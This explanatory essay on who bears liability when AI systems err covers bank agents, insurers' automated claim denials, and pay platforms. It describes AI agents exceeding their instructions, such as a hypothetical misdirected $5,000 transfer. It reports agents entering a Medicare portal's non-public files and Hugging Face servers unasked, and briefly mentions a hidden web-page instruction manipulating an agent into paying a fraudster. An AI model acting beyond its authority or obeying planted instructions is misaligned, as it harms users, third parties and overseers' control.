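Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI, acting on its own, caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law's definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), so it includes a lender's scoring model as well as an AI agent. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would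 have failed under this law.

Defendants keep their other defences and can still present evidence that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The California Assembly approved the final version of AB 316 by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), although the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The law keeps the ordinary rule of negligence, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists under existing law. A claimant must therefore still prove that the company was careless.

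Courts may find it difficult to separate the banned defence from the permitted one about foreseeability. A developer can no longer argue that its agent decided for itself to send the money, but it can use much of the same evidence to argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent with those instructions to send money at all. Unlike the first argument, the second lets the claimant reply with the developer's test results and earlier complaints.

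### Who loses the $5,000?

Suppose a woman in the United States gives an AI agent her bank username and password so it can review her spending. The agent notices that she has more in her checking account than she needs and sends $5,000 to an account it mistakes for her savings account. The account belongs to a stranger, who withdraws the money and disappears. She tells her bank the next morning.

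Regulation E, a set of federal rules on electronic payments, limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a customer whose login is lost or stolen loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can also lose any money taken after that deadline that a timely report would have protected. If these limits applied, the woman would lose no more than $50 and the bank would cover at least $4,950.

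US federal protections against unauthorised electronic transfers may not apply when a consumer's AI agent exceeds its instructions, because of how the regulation defines such transfers. *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, guidance from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, such as a card or password, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

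CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits "person" to human beings and organisations, so an AI agent is not one, but the customer would probably still bear the whole $5,000. The exclusion covers only transfers initiated by a person, but a transfer must also be initiated by a person to count as unauthorised. If the agent is the customer's tool, she arguably initiated the transfer herself. If it is the developer's tool, the developer is a person because it is an organisation, but she gave it her password, so the exclusion would probably apply.

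Her best argument comes from the CFPB's official commentary. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* makes a consumer fully liable if she gives someone an access device "and grants authority to make transfers" and that person exceeds the authority. This customer allowed the agent only to look at her account, so she can argue that this rule doesn't cover her. The bank would reply that the regulation's own exclusion depends on whether she handed over the password, not on why. The bank's reading fits the wording better, but a judge could find it harsh. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection laws and lead to litigation.

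The customer is better protected against thieves. If a criminal hacks the developer, steals her password and empties her account, the CFPB guidance treats the transfer as unauthorised, even though she shared the password voluntarily. Her carelessness doesn't increase her share of the loss. The outcome is less clear if the criminal never obtains the password but hides an instruction on a web page that causes the agent to pay him. She could argue that he initiated the transfer through the agent. The bank could answer that he merely deceived an agent to which she had given access. The guidance, most of which dates from 2021, does not discuss this kind of fraud.

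The method of payment also matters. Banks have treated online wire transfers as outside the federal limits, but Dryhurst and Mezzino (2026) report in *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims* on a ruling that may let customers challenge this. The case involved a man who lost $106,000 after a caller posing as bank staff took control of his phone.

The European Union's rules depend more on whether the customer agreed to the particular payment. Under the second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. A customer in France who had asked only for a review of her spending could say that she never consented to the €5,000 payment. Her bank would normally have to refund it by the end of the next business day, and proof that someone used the right password would not necessarily be enough to refuse.

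But she would bear the entire loss if she had failed to protect her login details, either deliberately or through gross negligence. The bank would argue that she did so by giving them to an agent. Her position would be stronger if the developer were registered as an account information service, a type of company that EU law allows to read people's accounts for them. Such companies must carry insurance and may use their access only for the service the customer requested.

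European banks must also normally check a payment of this size with two separate forms of identification, such as a password and a confirmation on the customer's phone. An agent that has only the customer's password would therefore usually be unable to make the payment. A bank that skipped the check would bear the loss unless the customer had acted fraudulently. If the phone displayed the amount and the recipient and the customer tapped "approve" without reading, the bank could argue that she had consented. EU legislators provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace much of this directive.

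The AI Act adds little for the customer, because it regulates how companies build and use AI rather than who refunds a payment. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act does not define an agent, and they list agents that handle invoices and payments as high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness.

If the bank does not have to refund her, the customer can try to recover the money under her contract with the developer. Software companies often limit their liability to what the customer has paid them over the past year. On a subscription of $20 a month that would be $240, leaving her $4,760 short. Meta has advertised more generous cover for Muse, the personal agent it launched in September 2026. According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, the cover pays up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and other problems. These sound like problems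 with purchases, so a misdirected bank transfer may not qualify. Even if it did, the customer would still lose $4,000 unless somebody recovered the money from the stranger.

### How the banks responded

On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts that the bank would not allow outside agents into customer accounts because of the danger of "rogue agents" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The bank warned customers who authorise such agents about a potential transfer of liability (The Paypers, 2026). Dimon also said that people who use agents "should understand the risk" (ABC Money, 2026, *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts*).

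Other banks followed within days. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab also block agents that log in as the customer. JPMorgan and Citigroup let agents read some data, such as balances, but not move money. The agents get this data through approved companies like Plaid, which connects bank accounts to other apps. Schwab is building a similar connection. International Business Times' *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Bank of America and Morgan Stanley have also restricted agents.

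Wells Fargo changed its terms from 24 November instead of imposing a general block. Customers use agents at their own risk, and the bank treats everything an agent does as authorised by the customer. Realtid reports that this includes actions beyond the agent's instructions. Customers must also withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep evidence that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. Wells Fargo explains that customers can give and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it cannot see this happen. According to National Law Review, JPMorgan has adopted similar terms on authorisation, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

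These terms cannot take away rights that federal law gives consumers, and any agreement to waive those rights breaks the law, according to CFPB guidance. If the woman reports the $5,000 transfer on Tuesday and tells her bank that the agent no longer has permission, but the agent sends another $2,000 on Wednesday, the second transfer no longer falls under the exclusion. The bank should bear almost all of that loss, whether or not she kept proof of her instructions to the agent. Citi's new terms seem even harder to enforce in one respect. According to Realtid, they make customers pay if an AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked, but the CFPB guidance treats a hacker's transfers as unauthorised.

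The terms could still affect the first $5,000, because the law on that transfer is uncertain and the bank can use them as evidence that the customer gave the agent authority. They may also discourage people from making valid claims. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Ally Bank, Citi and Chase have warned customers about such losses, but that the warnings do not automatically override consumer protection law.

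The banks have good security reasons for keeping agents out. A bank's computers cannot distinguish an agent with the right password from the customer, so the agent can do anything she can, and the bank has no separate record of the agent's actions. A customer who also shares her security codes defeats the second check that should stop a thief. National Law Review adds that criminals can disguise their own software as a legitimate agent or manipulate a real one into paying them. So far the danger is mostly potential. International Business Times notes that an Axios report about agents exceeding their instructions identified no confirmed financial losses, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms.

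Banks also have a commercial reason to restrict AI agents. A household with $10,000 in a checking account earns about $10 a year at the average rate of 0.1%, and could earn $330 to $500 in alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. Most people don't bother to move the money, but an agent could do it automatically every week. Banks would then lose cheap funds that they lend out at higher rates. One estimate, cited by National Law Review, puts the cost at $47 billion a year. NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained* reports that the bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, told analysts that agents mainly extend the competition for deposits that banks already face. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts customers' spending and moves their money to earn more interest.

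A ban on payments by outside agents protects both customers from mistakes and the banks' deposits, so the ban alone does not show which motive matters more. A refusal to allow payments even through a secure connection with strict limits would be better evidence of the banks' motive. Theo Wasserberg of the financial software company Embat told ABC Money that agents should have a digital mandate, like those businesses already give to people who act on their accounts, with defined limits and a record of who approved what. An agent with such a mandate could review spending but not move the $5,000. Scalable Capital, a German bank, already lets AI models place trades that the customer has approved, but not make payments or withdraw money, according to Hong.

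American banks may eventually have less choice about access. A 2024 federal rule required them to share account data, free of charge, with companies that a customer authorises. A court has blocked its enforcement, and the National Law Review article reports that the regulator is reconsidering who counts as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge a fee. JPMorgan's dispute with Plaid over fees ended in a paid agreement, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*.

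A bank that tries to block AI agents could also weaken its defence in court. If its software detects an outside agent and the bank lets the payment through anyway, the bank can hardly claim it believed the customer was at the keyboard.

### An agent that nobody told to intrude

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, although nobody had told it to break in. Hong describes the portal as a public service for Medicare statistics and mentions no lawsuit or penalty over the incident. The customer in the banking example chose her agent and gave it a password, but the portal's operator had no contract with the agent's developer and had given the agent no authority, so the operator would need a different kind of claim from the customer's.

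To prove negligence, the operator would have to show that OpenAI had been careless, for example by not limiting which websites the agent could reach, not testing whether it respected access restrictions, or not monitoring it closely enough to stop it. If the operator sued in California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that the intrusion was unforeseeable, or that the operator had protected its files badly.

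The argument that an intrusion was unforeseeable becomes weaker with every incident. A month after the Medicare intrusion, agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cybernews counts that break-in among dozens of hacking incidents involving AI agents. A developer whose agent entered a government portal at the end of 2026 would find it much harder to say that nobody could have expected it.

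The operator may have trouble proving a loss it can recover in negligence. Suppose an agent reads some files and changes nothing, but the operator spends A$200,000 on investigators. That is pure economic loss, for which Australian courts sometimes allow negligence claims, particularly when the claimant could not have protected itself. A government body that controls the security of its own website would have difficulty arguing that it could not protect itself.

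If an agent opened files that identified patients, the patients might have a claim of their own. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy without proving financial loss. But they must show that the defendant invaded their privacy intentionally or recklessly, not just carelessly.

Criminal law has a similar difficulty. Under Australia's Criminal Code, gaining unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the person intends to cause the access and knows it is unauthorised. The main American computer-crime statute likewise requires intentional access. These laws suit human hackers, who normally know what they are doing. An agent is not a person who can commit the crime, and its developer's employees may not have known that the portal existed. Prosecutors could easily convict an employee who told an agent to break in, but they would struggle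 to convict anyone who had only asked it to find health statistics.

European regulation does not fully fill this gap either. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act contains little on malicious misuse of agents, while the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against it. But misuse normally involves a person with bad intentions, and there was none in this case. The researchers also argue that the Act is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, a poor one for software that plans its own steps.

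A developer is in a worse legal position if it knows that its agents regularly break into other people's systems and keeps running the agents unchanged. Australia's Criminal Code treats a person as intending a result if she is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. It can also attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. One unexpected intrusion would rarely meet either test, but internal records of many earlier intrusions might.

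## What happens when the company running the system gains from its errors?

An insurer that refuses a valid claim keeps the money. By contrast, the lender that wrongly refused the baker lost the profit on her loan, and a developer gains nothing when its agent gets into somebody else's files. The insurer also chooses what its system predicts and how strict the threshold for refusal is, usually without telling its customers.

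The insurer finds out about wrongful payments much more easily than wrongful refusals. A wrongful payment appears in its accounts, where an auditor can find it later, but the insurer learns of a wrongful refusal only if the customer contests it. Customers can therefore lose out even if nobody at the company wants to cheat them. For example, managers might try a stricter version of the model on half of all claims. If spending falls by 3% and appeals hardly rise, they might adopt the new version because they believe it is more accurate.

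### How much wrongful refusals are worth

Suppose an insurer denies 500 people valid claims of $1,000 each. Each appeal costs the insurer $200 to handle, and 90% of appeals succeed. If 1% of the 500 people appeal, an average of 4.5 of those five win. The insurer pays out $4,500 and spends $1,000 on the appeals, so it keeps $494,500 of the $500,000 it owed. If half of the 500 appeal, it keeps $225,000.

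The insurer still gains after paying the winners what it owed them, because most of the people it refused never appeal. At the 1% appeal rate, it corrects only 0.9% of its wrongful denials. It would have to pay each winner about 111 times the original claim to cancel its gain from the 500 denials.

| Share who appeal | Wrongful denials corrected | Amount the insurer keeps | Payment to each winner that would remove the gain |
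|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | $494,500 | about $111,000 |
| 18% | 16.2% | $401,000 | about $6,000 |
| 50% | 45% | $225,000 | $2,000 |

The example leaves out fines, bad publicity and customers who move to another insurer. Competition may also force the insurer to pass on part of the saving as lower premiums, though that does little for the people it refused.

A company can also gain from approving too much. Many large American employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Brewer (2026), in *Employers Say United Health Double Dealt With Claims*, reports that Aramark, Kraft Heinz and other employers accuse UnitedHealth of approving bogus claims worth millions of dollars and collecting undisclosed fees on them. No court has tested that accusation yet, but an administrator paid this way would have a reason to approve claims it should reject.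 A conflict of interest can also affect who may use a service, as when banks block AI agents and so protect their own cheap deposits.

### What a high reversal rate shows

American health insurance offers the most evidence on such conflicts. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, lets its members choose a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care. The insurer must spend at least 85% of its revenue on care and on improving quality, but if it is already above that level, it keeps everything it saves by refusing to pay for care.

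Insurers often require prior authorisation, which is their approval of care before it begins. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after an illness or operation. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

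The 95% reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appealed. Out of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed 180 and insurers reversed 171. Nobody reconsidered the other 820, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if all 820 were correct, to about 99%, if none were. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, as are those with a determined relative. Some reversals don't show a mistake either, because the doctor may have supplied a missing document or the insurer may have found it cheaper to pay than to argue.

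Reversal rates on appeal can also exaggerate the differences between kinds of care. According to Healthcare Dive, insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 95% for nursing facilities. But patients appealed about a third of the denials for the first two and a smaller share for nursing facilities. As a share of all denials, insurers reversed roughly 12%, 14% and 17%.

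HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care. This is a safe inference, but nobody knows how many patients were affected. According to Connole, the insurers' trade association, AHIP, replied that the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of this care. Such variations are a good reason to check requests, but they do not explain why insurers reversed nearly every nursing-facility denial that anyone challenged.

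### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes the lead case. Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

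The tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth followed its estimates instead of the advice of patients' doctors, and threatened to fire employees who departed from the estimates. According to the newsletter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days, which is less than five hours for an average stay of 20 days.

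The "90% error rate" that news stories and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict is the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it has the weakness described above. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, UnitedHealth corrected fewer than one denial in 500. But the appeal rate the inspector general found for nursing-facility admissions was 90 times as high, so any estimate of what the company gained depends heavily on which rate applies.

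UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegation. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it told the court that only doctors refuse care, and that they don't rely on nH Predict to do so. Its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but must refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors. The coordinators use the tool to prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging help at home, and to help choose when to review whether the patient still needs to stay.

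Even on this account, nH Predict could affect who loses cover. A patient first reviewed on day 12 can lose cover that day, while a similar patient first reviewed on day 20 keeps it for at least another eight days. UnitedHealth Group adds that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment. The coordinators' training, targets and appraisals would show how free they were to use that judgment.

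The inspector general's figures, often cited in the dispute, do not settle it. NaviHealth handled half of all nursing-facility requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. But these requests were for admission in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool for either. If UnitedHealth is right, something else explains the denials, such as the criteria naviHealth's doctors apply, the pressure on its staff or the kinds of patients it handles.

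No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim had to assume they were, because UnitedHealth had asked him to dismiss the case before trial. Patients must normally finish a four-stage Medicare appeal before they can sue. Tunheim waived this rule, partly because the plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever a patient won, and that it paid the few claims that got near the last stage so that none could reach a court.

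But Tunheim also held that federal Medicare law overrides five of the plaintiffs' seven claims. One of these was insurance bad faith, a state-law claim that in many states can make an insurer pay far more than the original benefit if it unreasonably refuses to cover someone. This claim is the best suited to the problem in the example, where the company keeps almost all of its gain after paying ordinary compensation. The two surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. If a jury found that doctors did make them, UnitedHealth would win even if it had pressed those doctors to save money.

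The plaintiffs will see evidence about the company's motives. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over its projected savings from buying naviHealth, records of how it appraised, paid and disciplined the people who made care recommendations, and documents from its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth had argued that ordinary profit-seeking does not prove bad faith. The magistrate judge let the company withhold nH Predict's data, rules and source code, so the plaintiffs may not learn exactly how the tool calculates.

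The magistrate judge also cited a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care following a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. Because both began that year, the increase does not show whether the software or the contractor's staff caused it.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October 2026 to name their expert witnesses. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* dismissed part of that suit and let the rest continue.

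### When a doctor signs the refusal

A promise that doctors will decide offers little protection if they barely look at each case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 requests would take about 100 hours, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* describes the lawsuit that followed.

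The system, called PxDx, checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna covers the procedure. It uses a fixed rule rather than a learning model, and it lets doctors sign the mismatches in batches. Cigna called ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how and when it uses PxDx. It also said the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Patients can still receive an unexpected bill. The judge gave Cigna a partial win, and HEALTH CARE un-covered reported in October 2026 that Cigna was still fighting the case.

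Legislators have responded by allowing only clinicians to refuse care. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, insurers may use AI to help review requests, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care on medical grounds. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, goes further by requiring a medical director to review each medical refusal individually, using independent medical judgment. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage also require a doctor or another suitable professional to review a medical refusal before the insurer issues it. State laws generally cannot regulate those plans because federal law overrides them, which is also why Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth.

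Arizona's wording would make it hard to defend signing denials in batches. But none of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or stops an insurer from setting targets for its doctors. They also do not apply to approvals, so an insurer can let software approve the easy requests and send the rest to a doctor, who knows the software did not approve them.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Prior authorisation used to be rare in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors directly. Traditional Medicare required fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023, while private Medicare plans made nearly 50 million, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need approval for services such as steroid injections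 into the spine, nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds.

Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS encouraged them to use AI. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS pays them a percentage of the savings, which it calculates from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". The contractors that normally process Medicare claims receive only the cost of their reviews. Under safeguards CMS added for the pilot, a clinician must review every denial, the company loses its fee for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay.

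Taking back the fee works only for refusals that somebody contests. If a company earned 10% of each $1,000 saved, the 500 wrongful denials in the earlier example would bring it $50,000. It would lose $450 of this if 1% of patients appealed, and $22,500 if half did. The wording of the payment rule might also let the company earn a fee from its own delay, because a patient may give up after weeks of waiting, and the request then never becomes a paid claim even though it was not refused.

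Delays were common at first. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed the opening date for its online portal and then an extended deadline, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. CMS also questioned patterns of denials by Virtix Health in Washington. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the technical problems had not affected its clinical reviews.

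These letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that earlier records from the same lawsuit show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious, noting that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had previously taken about two weeks to complete.

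One of the vendors, Cohere Health in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* contrasts this claim with an estimate by federal and company officials that only 62% of Texas requests were approved on the first attempt. Both statements could be true if clinicians refused or returned the other 38%. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that busy clinicians will often disagree with the software.

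The pilot has reduced the use of these services. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and during the first six months of 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, relative to other states, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%. The use of services that did not need approval did not change significantly, so prior authorisation probably caused the fall. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary. The vendors' fees do not depend on whether it was necessary unless patients appeal or the quality scores reflect the difference.

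In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies for certain claims. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled, and a stopgap spending law that runs until 11 December 2026 left WISeR in operation.

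### Why other customers may want refusals

Doctors also have a conflict of interest, because traditional Medicare pays them for each service. They gain from unnecessary treatment, just as an insurer gains from refusing necessary treatment. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, far faster than the number of patients with wounds could have grown. Taxpayers and other patients pay for unnecessary treatment, and an unnecessary operation also puts the patient at risk. CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste.

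UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly because private plans could control costs better than the government. If an insurer with 100,000 members avoids paying for $10 million of useless care, it can cut the average premium by $100 a year. An insurer that approved everything would be easy to defraud, and its honest customers would pay for the fraud.

This is a good argument for checking claims, but not for letting the company keep what it saves through its errors. There are also other ways to save money. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the health research organisation KFF attributed the pilot's savings largely to one treatment whose makers had inflated its price. Medicare can cut an inflated price for everyone without choosing which patients to refuse treatment.

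### Platforms that set pay and settle disputes

A ride-hailing platform sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, and keeps the difference. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber began varying fares and pay by algorithm in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Adjusted for inflation, drivers' hourly earnings before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19.

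Uber disputed the figures and said it guarantees drivers at least the minimum wage. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. Hourly earnings can also fall because more drivers are competing for the same passengers, and part of Uber's share pays for costs such as insurance. Still, the study shows how hard such a change is to notice. A rise in Uber's share from 25% to 29% takes an extra 80p from a £20 fare, which adds up to £800 over 1,000 such trips.

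A driver also has no correct figure to check his pay against, whereas an insurer's customer can compare a refusal with her policy. No contract or law fixes Uber's share of each fare, so the conflict of interest lies less in errors than in the objective Uber gives its algorithm. A driver can judge that objective only by comparing what passengers paid on many trips with what he received.

When a car rental company decides whether a customer damaged a car, it has a financial interest in the answer. In 2025 the car magazine *The Drive* reported that Hertz had billed a customer in Atlanta $440 after an AI scanner found a one-inch scuff on a wheel. The bill included $250 for the repair and $190 in fees. Hertz said that more than 97% of scanned cars had no billable damage. The scanner may well be more consistent than an employee, and it can protect customers from paying for somebody else's scratch.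 But if the fees exceed the cost of processing a bill, Hertz also profits whenever a customer pays a mistaken charge without disputing it.

When a platform judges between two of its users, its interest is harder to identify. *The Guardian* reported in August 2025 on a London woman who had rented a flat in Manhattan through Airbnb. The host accused her of causing more than £12,000 of damage and submitted photographs of a cracked coffee table. Airbnb reviewed them and told her to pay £5,314. She showed that the crack looked different between photographs and said somebody had altered the images. Airbnb accepted her appeal only after the newspaper asked about the case, and eventually refunded the £4,269 she had paid for her stay. It is unclear whether Airbnb used software in the first assessment.

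If a guest does not pay a host's claim, Airbnb may have to compensate the host itself, so it saves money by either charging the guest or rejecting the claim. It also has a reason to keep hosts happy, because a host with several flats brings in more fees than a guest who travels once a year. The guest therefore had to trust a company with a financial interest in the result to decide the claim fairly, though this does not show that Airbnb favoured the host in this case.

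### Ways to remove the gain

The simplest change is to stop paying people for refusals. CMS could pay the WISeR companies for the cost of each review, as it pays its other contractors, and insurers could drop targets that tie employees to a model's estimates. Reviewers would then have less reason to look for savings, but a flat fee for each case would reward haste unless somebody checked the quality of the work. The insurer itself would also still keep whatever it does not pay out.

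Audits of random samples can find wrongful denials that nobody appeals. In the earlier example, suppose independent clinicians re-examined a random 10% of denials and recognised every wrongful one among them. The audits and the few successful appeals would together catch about 54 of the 500 wrongful denials. The payment needed to remove the company's gain would then fall from 111 times the claim to about nine times, which a legislature might enact.

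A regulator could also estimate an insurer's total wrongful denials from a random sample. If auditors found 60 in a sample of 400, the true rate would probably be between 11.5% and 18.5%. Out of 10,000 denials, that is at least 1,150, and the regulator could charge the insurer for that number. Medicare's contractors already estimate total overpayments to doctors this way and demand the money back. The sample would identify only 60 of the patients, however, so the insurer would have to reopen the other cases to find the rest. Clinicians also disagree about what care is necessary, so two should judge each case independently. The auditors must sample approvals as well, or the safest course for the insurer would be to approve every doubtful claim at its other members' expense.

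Published figures are cheaper, but insurers can manipulate them. An insurer can lower its reversal rate by fighting appeals it ought to concede, and its denial rate by making requests so much work that doctors stop sending them. Since 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to publish their overall denial and reversal rates for prior authorisation, but an overall rate can hide a problem with one contractor or one kind of care. HHS OIG recommends that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. Publicity alone may not change much. AHA's *CMS should address inappropriate Medicare Advantage plan denials* (2018) reports that the inspector general had already found that insurers reversed 75% of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016.

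A duty of loyalty would require the company to put the affected person's interests before its own. Insurers generally owe their customers no such duty. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Group Online Tracking Suit Shrinks to Fiduciary Duty Claim* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania law may recognise one where customers have given up control, in that case over their medical data. But US federal law requires those who run workplace health plans to act solely in the members' interest.

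In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that an insurer that both decides and pays claims under an employee benefit plan has a conflict of interest, which judges must consider when they review a refusal. The conflict counts for less if the insurer separates its claims staff from its finance staff, or penalises inaccurate decisions whichever side they favour. An insurer could do the same with AI by separating the people who set the system's decision threshold from those responsible for the budget. But a member who wins under the law governing these plans usually recovers only the benefit and perhaps legal fees, so the insurer keeps most of what it gains from wrongful refusals. A duty of loyalty also doesn't suit a platform like Airbnb, which cannot put both the host and the guest first.

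An independent arbiter is better suited to settling disputes between users, but can create new problems. Since 2022, independent arbiters in the United States have settled many billing disputes between insurers and doctors outside their networks. TechTarget's *Judge dismisses No Surprises Act lawsuit against HaloMD* reports that HaloMD, a company that brings such cases for doctors, filed 22% of all disputes in the second quarter of 2025 and won 82% of those the arbiters decided. The insurer Anthem accused HaloMD of submitting ineligible claims, but a judge held that the law did not let her review the results. HaloMD may win often because it chooses strong cases. But an arbiter who earns a fee for each decision has a reason to accept doubtful cases, and a company that files thousands of them learns what persuades arbiters.

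When patients like Gene Lokken appeal a denial, an independent outside organisation already decides the first stage. It reviews only the denials that patients appeal, and if the plaintiffs are right, UnitedHealth could deny coverage again after losing. Medicare could forbid a new denial unless the patient's condition had changed, and could send the same organisation a random sample of the denials that nobody had appealed.

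## Can the affected person find out why and have the decision changed?

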